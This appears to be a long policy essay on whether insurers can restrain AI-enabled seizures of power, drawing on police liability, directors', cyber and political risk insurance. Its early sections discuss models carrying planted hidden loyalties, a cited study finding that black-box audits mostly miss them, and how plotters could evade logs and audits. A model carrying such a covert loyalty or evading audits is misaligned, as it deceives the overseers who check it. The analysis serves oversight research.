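Underwriters can't observe a buyer's intentions. A chief executive who plans to seize power can give the same answers on an application form as one who doesn't, and some may form such a plan only after applying. Secret government work is nearly as hard to assess. An insurer's staff would usually need security clearance to learn how an army uses a model, and a ministry could refuse to discuss that use even with the company that supplied the model.

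Hidden loyalties in a model leave some evidence, but finding it depends on what auditors can inspect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty in a model and found that tests of its answers mostly missed it, while checks of its training data did better. Forethought recommends that auditors see the training data, the model's internals, the training code and the history of changes to that code. An insurer could ask whether independent auditors had this access, although a company might be reluctant to show outsiders its most valuable secrets.

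An insurer can more easily check how a company divides power. Forethought suggests giving different teams control of different stages of development, having several people review all the code, and requiring more than one person to approve access to models without safeguards. A company can also record a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code calculated from its contents, and store copies in several places. If the fingerprint later changes, somebody has altered the model, but an unchanged fingerprint doesn't show that the model was free of hidden loyalties to begin with.

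Access logs record who used a model and what they asked it to do. They are useful only if they cover everyone, and Forethought warns that chief executives could demand unmonitored access, arguing that it makes them more productive or reduces legal risk. Even complete logs may be hard to interpret. People routinely search for software flaws in order to fix them, but the same search can help prepare an attack, so suspicious behaviour may become clear only over many sessions.

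Holmstrom proved that any information about a buyer's care, however unreliable, can improve an insurance contract if it adds to what the loss reveals and costs nothing to collect. An insurer can therefore charge a company more when its chief executive can switch off the logs, without knowing what the chief executive intends. It could also require the company to report any change in who has this access during the year, since an inspection in January is weak evidence of who has it in June. These measures make a plot harder and reward companies for good security, but a patient plotter might meet every standard until the day they acted.

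### Whether refusing an audit gives anything away

Refusing an audit looks suspicious because a safe company should want to prove that it is safe. In the example, 90 of 100 companies are safe and 10 are risky, and a perfect audit costs $20 million. A safe company that passes pays $120 million in total, which is less than the $150 million it is willing to pay. All the safe companies therefore accept the audit, and the insurer can conclude that any company that refuses is risky.

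Refusing an audit is much weaker evidence of risk if some companies have good reasons to refuse. Suppose that 30 of the safe companies do secret government work and cannot let auditors in. Then 40 companies refuse, and three-quarters of them are safe. Their average risk is 3.5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for all 100 companies, so a refusal justifies a higher premium but is weak evidence about any one company. If the insurer charged every company that refused their average expected cost of $350 million, the 30 safe ones would go uninsured.

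Passing an imperfect audit is also weak evidence that a company is safe. If the audit misses half of the risky companies and all the safe ones take part, 95 companies pass and the average cost of insuring them is about $153 million. That is slightly more than the safe companies will pay, even before adding the cost of the audit, so they would still leave. An audit that consists only of questioning a model could easily be this unreliable at detecting hidden loyalties, and a plotter who knew that would have no reason to refuse it.

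Rothschild and Stiglitz observed that if high-risk customers disclosed their risk, low-risk customers would be better off and nobody would be worse off. In their model, high-risk customers already pay premiums that match their risk, so they lose nothing by disclosing it. But an AI company that admitted to weak security might face lawsuits and investigations, and someone who admitted to a plot would go to prison. Insurers are therefore unlikely to get voluntary disclosure of these risks.

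An insurer may learn the most when a company refuses only part of an audit. Secret contracts could explain why a company keeps auditors away from its military work, but not why it lets them examine every employee's access except the chief executive's.

### Whether compulsory cover solves the problem

Governments often respond to adverse selection by making everyone buy insurance. In the example, the safe companies could no longer leave, so the premium would stay at $200 million. Each safe company would pay $100 million more than it cost to insure, and the excess would subsidise the risky companies. Einav and Finkelstein explain that in the simplest model the total benefit still rises, because every company values its cover at more than its expected claims.

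Running costs can change that result. If each policy cost $60 million to sell and administer, covering a safe company would cost $160 million but be worth only $150 million to it. Compulsory insurance would then waste $10 million on each safe company, though gains elsewhere might outweigh that. The cost would also be hard to spread because few companies build the most advanced models. With four safe companies and one risky one, the average premium would be $300 million before expenses.

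Compulsory cover keeps safe companies in the market, but it does not help an insurer identify the risky ones. It would also worsen moral hazard if premiums were flat, since companies that had gone uninsured would lose their reason to take care. A government would have to let insurers charge companies with poor security more, or require policies to leave part of the loss with the buyer.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours a compulsory scheme limited to catastrophic risks, partly because overconfident founders would buy too little cover voluntarily. This would at least make reluctant companies deal with an underwriter, though that would not necessarily make them safer. Compulsion would do less about abuse by the state, because nobody can force a government to insure itself, and a ruler who found the insurers' inspections inconvenient could abolish them.

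## Whether insurers restrain the people they insure

Moral hazard makes insured companies less careful, but an insurer has money at stake and may insist on precautions. If the precautions outweigh the carelessness, insured companies cause less harm than they would without insurance, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in whether insurance has this effect, although it did not pay for the research.

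### When insurance reduces harm

In the earlier example, an uninsured AI company that could afford a $10 billion loss chose to spend $30 million a year on security, which cut its annual chance of that loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If an insurer required the same spending as a condition of cover, the annual chance would still be 1 per cent, the same as without insurance.

If the company owns only $2 billion, it cannot pay the damages a court could award (it is "judgment-proof"). Security would then save it only $20 million a year, so the company does not buy it. An insurer that owed the full $10 billion and made security a condition of cover would halve the risk. But the premium would be at least $100 million a year, and going uninsured costs the company only $40 million a year on average, so it would buy this policy only if a law required it.

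Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm only where something has already weakened the incentive to be careful. In Trout's view, several things weaken it for frontier AI developers. They are racing for market share, rivals benefit from the safety research each developer pays for, and founders tend to be overconfident. An article from the Cato Institute explains that an insurer has its own reason to step in, because once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money it saves by preventing claims. According to Trout, how much the insurer actually does depends on the conditions in the table.

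| | Insurers do more to prevent losses when | They do less when |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | It is a large business with good records | It is a consumer or a small firm whose premium would not cover an inspection |
| Risk | One policy could produce a very large loss, and the law is clear and stable | Claims arrive years later, the technology changes quickly or criminals adapt |
| Insurer | It specialises in one industry, or its policyholders own it | It is a public fund that charges everyone a flat levy |
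| Market | One insurer dominates and keeps the benefit of its research | Rivals can copy its methods or take the customers it has made safer |

The studies that Trout collects give some support to the idea that insurers restrain the people they insure. American drivers who let an insurer monitor them became about 30 per cent safer. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made pollution worse, while insurance for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

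Trout applies the argument only to accidents, writing that "insurers will never replace the police." But American insurers cover cities for deliberate abuses by their police officers. This is the closest existing case to insuring public officials against their own misuse of power.

### How police insurers get their way

When someone successfully sues an American police officer for misconduct, the city almost always pays. The largest cities tend to bear this cost themselves, while most others buy insurance or join a pool with other local governments. Rappaport (2017) studied this market in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police*, using insurers' documents and more than thirty interviews with insurance staff, lawyers, police chiefs and consultants. He writes in a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the policies often cover assault, discrimination and even punitive damages.

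Insurers try to limit what this costs them. They help write departments' rules on matters such as strip searches and the use of force. They supply training videos and subsidise simulators in which officers practise deciding whether to shoot. Auditors read internal files and ride in patrol cars, and one insurer told Rappaport that she sent people to listen to gossip in bars where officers drank. Some insurers press departments to dismiss officers who attract too many claims, and departments have even dismissed their chiefs at an insurer's request.

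An insurer can back up its advice by raising the premium or refusing to renew the policy. In an interview with the University of Chicago Law School, Rappaport described an insurer who would telephone the city manager if a police department ignored him, and the manager would then ask the police chief to explain. In 2019 the chief in St Ann, Missouri, agreed to ban high-speed chases over traffic offences and minor, non-violent crimes. He said higher insurance rates would otherwise have meant losing ten officers from a department of 48, according to a summary of a *Washington Post* report by the NCJA, an American criminal justice association.

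*When Cops Get Sued, Can Insurers Force Reforms?* (Bayles, 2019) describes what can happen when a city does not comply with its insurer's demands. Maywood, a Californian city of about 30,000 people, faced 14 police misconduct lawsuits in 2008. Its insurance pool made further cover conditional on a programme of reforms, which the city council promised but did not carry out. The pool withdrew cover in 2010, and Maywood closed its police department and hired the county sheriff instead.

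Recorded violent crimes in Maywood fell from 151 in 2009 to 88 in 2014, but its former police chief said that residents waited much longer for help. In 2015 the sheriff's department came under a federal agreement to reform its policing in another part of the county. The pool's withdrawal protected its other members from Maywood's losses, but it is harder to say whether it gave Maywood's residents better policing.

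### Abuses that insurers overlook

Police insurers pay most attention to abuses that quickly lead to large claims, such as unjustified shootings. An unlawful search that injures nobody usually brings the victim little or no compensation. Racial bias is a serious problem in policing but rarely features in expensive cases, as Preis points out in a 2018 review of Rappaport's work for the legal scholarship site Jotwell. Similarly, a government that used AI to track a million people might harm each of them too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and its insurer would then have little reason to object.

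Insurers also give small towns little attention, because the towns' premiums are too low to cover much inspection. Some towns have policies with no deductible, so the insurer pays for even the smallest losses.

Some wrongly convicted people have received more than $1 million for each year they spent in prison, and people whom the courts later clear have spent about 13 years there on average. But the claim arrives long after the police hid evidence or forced a confession. By then the law may have changed, and the insurance manager who ignored the risk may have left. Rappaport suggests on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that insurers could charge more to police departments that do not record interrogations, but he knew of no insurer that did so. None of the eight insurers he questioned had worked out how much of the premium was due to the risk of wrongful convictions.

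Rappaport also suggests changing which claims a policy covers. Police policies have traditionally paid for misconduct during the policy year, even if the victim sues decades later. A "claims-made" policy pays for claims made during the year, which makes it much easier to price. But its premium mostly reflects past misconduct, so it is a poor guide to what officers' current conduct will cost. Insurers would face the same difficulty with hidden loyalties in AI, since an engineer could plant one years before anyone noticed its effects.

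### The evidence from Vallejo

Rappaport does not claim to have proved that insurance reduces police misconduct. He told the University of Chicago Law School that whether insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard is "the big question". The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of misconduct because it also depends on how lawyers and juries feel about the police. *Is Police Behavior Getting Worse?* (Ouss and Rappaport 2020) used 23 years of insurance claims instead. Rappaport told Bayles that the rate of claims had gently declined while lawsuits rose. Insurers may have contributed to that decline, but so may many other changes in policing.

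Clark (2026), in *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight*, studied a single city, Vallejo, California, whose insurance changed abruptly. Vallejo belonged to a pool that charged its members largely according to payroll, so police misconduct had little effect on the price. In 2017, settlements involving Vallejo's police made up more than 28 per cent of everything the pool paid. The pool decided to make Vallejo bear the first $2.5 million of a claim, up from $500,000, and the city left in July 2018.

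Vallejo then obtained cover through another association of public bodies, with a $2 million deductible. The city's annual contribution rose from about $390,000 to $850,000 in the first year and to $2.4 million five years later. The city also appointed a risk manager.

Clark had no consistent monthly record of misconduct, so he or she measured how many violent crimes the police cleared, meaning that somebody was arrested, charged and sent for prosecution. Clark then combined data from 893 other Californian agencies, which had not made the same insurance change, to estimate how many crimes Vallejo would have cleared without it. This method is called a synthetic control.

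Before July 2018, the predicted number of monthly clearances was typically within about five of the true number, which averaged 34. The results were erratic for seven months after the change. From the eighth month until the study ended in December 2019, Vallejo cleared about 30 more crimes a month than predicted. Clark repeated the procedure for 248 agencies whose insurance had not changed in this way, and only one showed a larger effect. Complaints from the public about Vallejo's officers fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, while the department's own investigations rose from 6 to 12.

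Clark calls the increase a near doubling, but actual clearances never reached twice their earlier average. Much of the gap comes from the model's prediction that clearances would otherwise have fallen steeply. Clark ended the study when he did partly because of the pandemic and partly because the model later predicted implausible numbers of crimes.

A rise in crime could also explain some of the increase in cleared crimes. In the twelfth month after the change, the model's estimates were 30 extra cleared crimes and 26 extra reported crimes. Clark argues that crime does not explain the result, but the estimates for reported crime are too imprecise to show whether he is right. When he ran the model as if the insurance had changed a year earlier, the estimate was a drop of about 11 clearances a month. He takes this to mean that the main estimate is cautious, but the police may have been recovering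 from an unusually bad year.

The study is reasonable evidence that something changed in Vallejo's police department after 2018, but much weaker evidence that insurance reduces abuse, because a department can solve more crimes and still mistreat people.

### Why some scholars doubt that insurers prevent harm

Vallejo's new policy left the city to pay up to $2 million of a claim, four times as much as before. If this higher deductible changed the police, they improved because the city had less insurance. Trout notes that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a deductible is an absence of insurance. They think most of insurers' efforts to reduce risk limit the carelessness that insurance creates, but rarely make people safer than they would have been without insurance.

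Abraham and Schwarcz add that competition makes prevention less worthwhile for insurers. If an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium without paying for the improvement. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have a large effect on behaviour. Both sides agree that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses, so they disagree mainly about how often they succeed.

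Insurers might even resist reforms that would reduce harm. O'Rourke, Binder and Su, in *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform*, argue that insurers care more that losses are predictable than that they are low. An insurer can profit from a violent police department by charging it a high premium, but it has no data to price an untested reform with.

In 2020 campaigners in Culver City, California, wanted to halve the police budget and send unarmed staff to some emergencies. The city's insurance broker warned that the plan could leave the city unable to get insurance. The council did not cut the budget, and raised it by 6 per cent the following year. This is only one case, and the council might have rejected the plan anyway. But an AI developer that wanted to try a new way of limiting its chief executive's power might similarly find that its insurer preferred a familiar security checklist.

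### Lessons from directors' and cyber insurance

Insurers could use directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance to restrain chief executives, but they seem to have done little of this. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout this market for their 2010 book *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*. They found that insurers considered how well a company was run when setting the price, but did very little to monitor or improve its management afterwards.

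*Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, lists seven ways insurers can intervene, including pricing, contract terms, advice on preventing losses and lobbying for public regulation. Baker and Griffith explain why directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers do little to supervise managers: managers choose the insurance largely for their own protection and have little wish to pay for someone to supervise them. A D&O insurer has to sell its policy to the people it would supervise, whereas a police insurer can complain about the police chief to the city manager.

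Cyber insurance involves technology more like AI, but Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that its history gives little reason to expect insurers to make AI companies safer. Cyber insurers have struggled to tell which customers have good security, so they base premiums largely on simpler facts like a company's size and industry. They have also sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. Lawyers supplied by an insurer after a break-in have prevented outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence in a lawsuit against it.

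Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and they have largely agreed on basic protections to require, such as a second proof of identity at login. Even a premium based only on a company's size can discourage it from expanding too fast. To stop lawyers from hiding evidence, Trout favours laws that require companies to disclose incidents and hold them liable for catastrophes even without proof of negligence.

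These improvements would help most against accidents and outside attackers. A scan can find a weakness that lets an outsider into a company's network, but a chief executive who plans to misuse the company's AI may already have permission to use everything the plan requires.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Police insurers can learn from a steady flow of claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of departments normally has 40 claims a year. If better training cut that number to 20, the insurer would probably notice within a year, because chance alone rarely changes the total by more than about 12.

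Suppose an insurer covers five frontier AI developers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a catastrophic misuse. The insurer would expect one catastrophe every 20 years. If its inspections halved the risk, it would expect one every 40 years, and nobody could detect the improvement soon enough to be useful. Trout argues that insurers work harder to prevent catastrophic losses because they can't afford to wait for claims. That is plausible, but they could work harder without knowing which precautions succeed. To find out, they would have to rely on tests and near misses, which a plotter would try to conceal.

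Police cases also involve far smaller sums than a seizure of power could cost. Clark cites *Washington Post* records showing that 19 cities together paid at least $398 million in misconduct settlements in 2019. That total is only about a third more than the $300 million of cover that OpenAI alone has reportedly secured.

An insurer also needs someone who has authority over the wrongdoer and would rather stop the abuse than pay for it. In a small city, that person is often the city manager. In an AI company, an independent board could fill this role. There may be nobody to fill it if the chief executive controls the board or if the person abusing power is the head of state.

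The threat to withdraw cover is also weaker against a rich company or a national government. Unlike Maywood, they can often manage without insurance, as the largest American cities already do. Police insurers take misconduct seriously because they expect a court to make the city pay, and no insurer could count on that after a seizure of power.

The comparison holds best for abuses by local officials. If a city's police used AI to pick out suspects and repeatedly arrested the wrong people, the victims could sue in the ordinary courts and the city's insurer would soon see the claims. The insurer could require officers to check the system's results before making an arrest, just as insurers already require rules on car chases. This would work only if the policy did not exclude AI and the victims could prove enough harm to make a claim worthwhile.

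## Political risk insurance and recovery from states

When a national government does the harm, rather than a city's police, there may be no court that can make it pay. Victims must then persuade the government to pay or find the money elsewhere. Some can get it from political risk insurance, which covers investors and lenders against hostile acts by the government of the country where they invest, and against political violence there. The US government has sold some form of it since 1948.

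### What investors can buy

A typical buyer is a company building a mine or a power station abroad, or a bank that lends it the money. There are four main kinds of cover.

| Cover | What goes wrong | What the investor usually has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Expropriation | The government takes the investment, openly or by degrees | The government's acts, and not a business failure, caused the loss |
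| Political violence | War, revolution, a coup, riots or terrorism | Damage to property, or income lost because of the violence |
| Currency transfer | The government stops the investor from changing local money into dollars or sending it abroad | An official restriction, since a fall in the exchange rate does not count |
| Breach of contract | The government breaks an agreement with the investor | Often an arbitration award that the government has refused to pay |

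UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, surveyed insurers for *Derisking investment for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2025). All of them covered expropriation, 96 per cent covered currency restrictions, and 89 per cent covered political violence.

Governments seldom announce an expropriation. They may raise a foreign company's taxes, then cancel its permits, then freeze its bank accounts until the business is worthless, without ever formally seizing it. The law firm Clifford Chance's *A Guide to Political Risk Insurance* (2025) calls this "creeping" expropriation and advises buyers to make sure their policies cover it. Even a policy that does may pay nothing for a partial loss, because insurers typically pay only when the investor has lost the whole insured investment, according to Hansen's *And then I woke up!* (2001).

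Political risk insurers class coups as political violence, and they have paid for losses from at least one. In 2011 the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), then the US government's political risk insurer, insured the American International School of Bamako, in Mali. Soldiers seized power the following year, and the school evacuated its staff and closed for a time. In February 2013 OPIC paid the school almost $1.4 million for lost income, according to an agency official in TXF's *OPIC* (2016).

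Yearly premiums usually run from 0.5 to 3 per cent of the investment's book value (its value in the company's accounts), and insurers typically pay no more than 90 per cent of that value, according to IISD's *To Transform the International Investment Regime, Look to Political Risk Insurance*. An investor whose factory has a book value of $200 million would pay between $1 million and $6 million a year. With 90 per cent cover, the investor would receive $180 million if the government took the factory, and would lose the other $20 million and all expected profits. Most policies also impose a waiting period before payment, often six months or a year for expropriation, in case the government reverses its decision.

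Most sellers of political risk insurance are public bodies. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), part of the World Bank Group, insures investments in developing countries. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), OPIC's successor, offers up to $1 billion of cover for 3 to 20 years and can insure the full value of an investment, according to the Center for Global Development's *From Debt Swaps to War Zones*. Many other countries sell cover through export credit agencies, which help their own companies do business abroad. Private sellers include AIG, Chubb and the syndicates at Lloyd's of London.

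The Berne Union, the industry's main association, reports in *Export Credit & Investment insurance* that its members sold $34.5 billion of new political risk cover in 2025, 18.4 per cent less than the year before. Export credit agencies sold $21.9 billion of it and private insurers $7.5 billion.

Members also paid a record $11.1 billion in claims, but that total includes claims on ordinary trade credit, such as foreign customers' unpaid bills. Political claims on investments and longer-term loans came to about $4.5 billion. Russia accounted for $3.1 billion of this, not counting the disputes over Western aircraft held there, so one country can evidently account for most of a year's political losses.

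### From the government's act to the payment

In 1994 the American company CalEnergy began work on two geothermal power projects in Indonesia. The state electricity company, PLN, promised to buy the power for thirty years at a price in dollars, and the government guaranteed this promise. CalEnergy also bought insurance from OPIC and Lloyd's. *Lessons From Foreign Investment Disputes* (Fitzgerald, 2003) follows the company's claim from beginning to end.

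Indonesia's currency collapsed in 1997. A dollar had cost about 2,450 rupiah when the parties signed the contract, and within months of the collapse it cost about 15,000. PLN could not pass the increase on to its customers. Presidential decrees suspended or postponed most private power projects, and in the summer of 1998 PLN failed to pay for electricity from CalEnergy's first plant.

An investor in this position first has to tell its insurers. Clifford Chance's *Claiming under Political Risk Insurance* (2025) advises buyers to consider doing so as soon as problems arise, even though it may still be unclear whether the government is expropriating anything. A late payment, for example, may or may not be the start of a seizure.

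CalEnergy then had to establish that Indonesia owed it money. A government violates international law if it blocks the agreed way of settling a contract dispute or refuses to pay the resulting award, but not merely by breaking the contract. CalEnergy won more than $570 million from PLN in arbitration in May 1999 and began a second case against the government, which had guaranteed PLN's debts. A Jakarta court ordered the second case to stop and threatened everyone involved with fines of $1 million a day. The arbitrators moved their hearings to the Netherlands. The government then pressured the arbitrator it had appointed to stay away, but the others ruled against the government in October 1999.

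OPIC and Lloyd's paid CalEnergy $290 million a month later, about a year and a half after PLN first missed a payment. In return, CalEnergy handed over its rights in the project and the awards. OPIC began negotiating with Indonesia, with help from the US ambassador.

The owners of the Karaha Bodas power project, which Indonesia suspended in the same crisis, had to collect compensation themselves. They won $261 million in December 2000 from PLN and the state oil company, Pertamina, and tried to seize Pertamina's money abroad. They froze $320 million in New York, but a judge found that 95 per cent of it belonged to the Indonesian government rather than Pertamina, which left about $16 million. More than two years after winning, they were still in court in several countries.

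### How insurers recover the money

An insurer that has paid a claim can pursue the government in the investor's place, a right known as subrogation. Investment treaties usually recognise this right, but IISD reports that public insurers rarely bring such cases in their own name. They prefer to have the investor start arbitration and pass on whatever it wins, up to the amount the insurer paid. If arbitration is unavailable or the government ignores the result, they turn to diplomacy. Germany refuses to insure new investments in countries that have not reimbursed it.

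The Center for Global Development calculates that the US agencies OPIC and DFC paid 311 claims worth about $1.06 billion between 1971 and 2024 and recovered $1.02 billion, or 96 per cent. Few insurers can draw on the US government's influence. Berne Union members as a whole recovered about 45 per cent of what they paid between 1996 and 2008, according to MIGA figures cited in Karagöz's *The Law of Foreign Investment Insurance*.

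Recovery also depends on what caused the loss. Of the nine claims MIGA had paid by about 2017, it recovered its money from the host governments in both expropriation cases but in none of the seven that arose from war, terrorism or unrest. A government that has taken a power station has gained an asset and may want to settle. It is much less likely to pay for damage done by rebels, since it may see itself as another of their victims.

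This kind of pressure does not work on some governments. In March 2026 President Trump announced that DFC would insure ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, and the agency promised up to $20 billion of reinsurance. The Center for Global Development objected that DFC could never recover its losses from Iran, so American taxpayers would bear them.

### Whether the World Bank's backing deters governments

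A government that seizes a project insured by MIGA has a dispute with an institution it partly owns, since MIGA's shareholders are its member countries. The government may also need loans from the World Bank, which belongs to the same group as MIGA. MIGA uses this leverage to bring the government and the investor together before their dispute leads to a claim. National public insurers do much the same through their countries' embassies.

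MIGA has paid very few claims. Devex's *Meet MIGA, the World Bank agency coming of age* reported ten in about three decades, and MIGA's head attributed the low number to the agency's early intervention in disputes. By comparison, OPIC and DFC have paid 311 claims, and DFC (2026) reports that they have issued more than 3,000 policies.

MIGA would probably have had few claims even if it deterred nobody. It chooses which projects to insure and must first get the host government's approval, which excludes some hostile governments. UNCTAD reports that more than half of MIGA's cover goes to the financial sector, mainly for reserves that international banks must keep at local central banks. These reserves may be safer from seizure than a mine. A fair test of deterrence would compare similar projects with and without MIGA's cover rather than count claims.

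American backing did not stop Indonesia in 1998, when the country was short of dollars and paying CalEnergy would have used up more of them. The threat of losing future loans and investment seems most likely to work on a government that can afford to meet its obligations and expects to need foreign money later. A ruler who believed that AI had made the country self-sufficient would have less reason to fear that loss.

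### ITT's claim in Chile

The best-known dispute over political risk insurance began with an American conglomerate, International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), that wanted to keep Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, out of office. ITT owned 70 per cent of the Chile Telephone Company and valued its investment at $153 million. Allende, a Marxist, won the most votes in the September 1970 presidential election but not a majority, so the legislature had to choose the president. ITT's chief executive, Harold Geneen, expected Allende to nationalise the telephone company.

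*ITT Actions Cause Suspicion of Involvement in a Chilean Coup* (Sobel, 2023) reports that Geneen then offered as much as $1 million towards any US government plan to unite Allende's opponents in the legislature. John McCone, a former head of the CIA who sat on ITT's board, took the offer to the CIA and to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger later wrote that he had turned the money down because covert action was "not a field for private enterprise". ITT's representatives in Chile stayed in regular contact with CIA operatives and Allende's opponents.

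Allende took office in November 1970. ITT organised a group of American companies to lobby Washington about Chile, while negotiating with the new government. In April 1971 Chile offered about $13 million for the telephone company, less than a tenth of ITT's valuation. Talks broke down in August, and on 29 September the government took control of the business. One of ITT's executives drew up a plan to disrupt the Chilean economy, but nothing came of it.

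ITT claimed about $95 million from OPIC. OPIC refused to pay in 1973, arguing that ITT had not met its obligations under the insurance contracts. At the time, critics were accusing ITT of plotting to overthrow Allende. ITT went to arbitration, and in November 1974, more than three years after the takeover, the arbitrators decided that OPIC had to pay.

By then the armed forces had overthrown Allende, in September 1973, and the new military regime was willing to compensate ITT. In December 1974 it formally expropriated ITT's shares, a move the company called a procedural step towards payment, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chile Formally Takes ITT Stake In Phone Firm* (1974).

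According to Dow Jones News Service's *ITT Settles Chile Claims with OPIC*, Chile agreed in the settlement to pay more than $100 million for ITT's shares and loans, partly in notes (promises to pay later) issued by its state development corporation. OPIC bought some of the notes from ITT for cash and guaranteed others. ITT therefore got some of its money at once, and OPIC took on the risk that Chile would not pay.

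### Why lobbying did not cost ITT its cover

The arbitrators had to decide what the contracts prohibited, not whether ITT had behaved well. Some of their reasons appear in the notes to the award, *International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation, Sud America v. Overseas Private Investment Corporation* (1974). ITT had mostly tried to influence its own government. The CIA refused ITT's money but never suggested that the discussions were improper, and it kept in touch with the company afterwards. The evidence did not show that the US government had acted because of ITT's efforts.

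The arbitrators noted that the policy ITT urged was also at least partly consistent with the 1961 law behind the insurance programme, which declared that the spread of communism endangered American security. OPIC could hardly treat a company as having broken its contract by asking the government to pursue one of the government's own stated aims.

OPIC had a stronger argument about disclosure. An investor breached the contracts by knowingly withholding information significant to the project or material to its claim, though it could remedy the breach. ITT had not told OPIC about the lobbying group. But OPIC's president had never told other insured companies in the group that joining it, or failing to mention it, broke their contracts.

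The arbitrators also had to deal with ITT's loans to the telephone company. The contracts did not generally cover losses from insolvency, and Chile's measures had weakened the company's finances before it was nationalised. A 1983 law report of the award lists "creeping" expropriation among the issues, because the government's earlier measures could count as part of the taking.

Later rules dealt more directly with investors who caused their own losses. A 1978 American law barred OPIC from paying if the main cause of a loss was bribery for which the investor had been convicted. MIGA's 1985 founding convention excludes losses from government acts for which the investor was responsible. OPIC's standard contracts from the 1980s excluded expropriations caused mainly by the investor's unreasonable conduct. The ITT affair may have encouraged these changes, although the 1978 law also followed bribery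 scandals at many other American companies.

ITT might have won even under the later contracts. Allende's government seized other American businesses within weeks of taking office and planned to nationalise the copper mines, so OPIC would have struggled to prove that ITT's scheming was the main reason for the takeover. An AI company that helped to attack a foreign government's computers, and then lost its data centre in that country, would have a much weaker case, because ITT only offered help, which the US government declined.

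### What this cover could do about AI misuse

Suppose a foreign company owns a data centre in a country whose president uses AI to take permanent control of the state. Expropriation cover could pay if the new regime seizes the data centre, political violence cover if fighting damages it, and currency cover if the regime stops the company from sending its profits home. If there is no fighting and the data centre keeps running as before, the company has no claim, even though the country has lost its democracy. An AI-enabled seizure of power might well happen this way, since the plotters would need fewer people and perhaps less force.

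The regime might also leave the company in place and order it to reserve half its computers for state surveillance. Because the company would still own a working business, an insurer could argue that the loss was not total and that the order was ordinary regulation. ITT's contracts excluded losses from measures reasonably related to a government's constitutional aims, but only if the measures were neither arbitrary nor discriminatory and did not violate international law. Under similar terms, a claim would not automatically fail if the ruler rewrote the constitution, provided that someone outside the country decided the claim.

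Most of the companies that build the strongest AI are in the United States and China, where there is little of this insurance. MIGA covers developing countries, and DFC insures investments abroad, so neither would protect an American company from the American government. Private insurers cover some investments in rich countries. The Berne Union recorded $547 million of new political risk cover for the United States in 2025 and almost $1.5 billion for China, but a single large AI data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars. That is more than MIGA's total assets, which were about $4.5 billion in September 2026, according to the World Bank's *Financial Results*.

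An AI developer that licensed a model to a foreign ministry could insure against the ministry's refusal to pay. The insurance would protect the developer's income but do nothing for people whom the ministry used the model to track or imprison. When soldiers seized power in Mali, the American school's insurance covered its lost income but did not compensate ordinary Malians for losing their elected government.

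Protecting foreigners separately could even help a new regime. The regime could honour its contracts with insured investors, keep their money in the country and abuse only its own citizens, who have no powerful insurer. The investors' home governments would then have one less reason to object.

Public insurers may be more useful when they refuse cover than when they sell it. In May 2022 Germany denied Volkswagen four investment guarantees for projects in China's Xinjiang region because of concerns about forced labour. A public insurer could also refuse to cover exports of AI systems for identifying protesters. This would make some sales riskier and more expensive, although a supplier confident of payment could go ahead without insurance.

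### Suing a government

People without insurance can try to sue the state that harmed them, but courts in one country generally cannot judge the government of another. Most exceptions to this rule, called sovereign immunity, help businesses more than victims of repression. For example, a 1976 American law allows people to sue foreign governments over commercial dealings, some seizures of property and some injuries inside the United States.

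*Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017) shows how narrow these exceptions can be. An American citizen living in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his calls and messages. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because part of the wrong, including the planning, took place abroad. A government that ran an AI surveillance system from its own capital could make the same argument. English judges have been more receptive. In 2022 the High Court allowed a Saudi satirist in London to sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones.

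The property exception is of little use against the victim's own government. In *Germany v. Philipp* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the exception does not cover property that a state takes from its own nationals. Even grave crimes do not necessarily remove immunity. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi forced labour and massacres, although Germany acknowledged the crimes.

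A claimant who wins against a state still has to find assets to seize. Embassies, warships and central bank reserves usually have separate protection, which leaves mainly commercial property, such as a state company's cargo. A court may then decide that the money a claimant has found belongs to a part of the state that does not owe the debt, as happened to the owners of the Karaha Bodas project.

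Citizens can sometimes sue their government at home or in an international human rights court, but only while the government accepts the court's authority. Russia was for years one of the largest sources of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, it left the system and passed a law against carrying out the court's later judgments. A company might similarly avoid liability if it gained control of the courts where its victims could sue.

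### A treaty that makes states pay without proof of fault

In January 1978 a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris from its nuclear reactor. Canada and the Soviet Union had both joined the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a state that launches a spacecraft pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. So Canada did not have to prove what had gone wrong inside a secret military satellite.

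Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up and claimed about 6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million, without admitting liability. The convention provides for a commission to settle such disputes, but its decision is only a recommendation unless both sides agree in advance to be bound by it. Canada therefore settled its claim by negotiation and recovered about a fifth of what it had spent.

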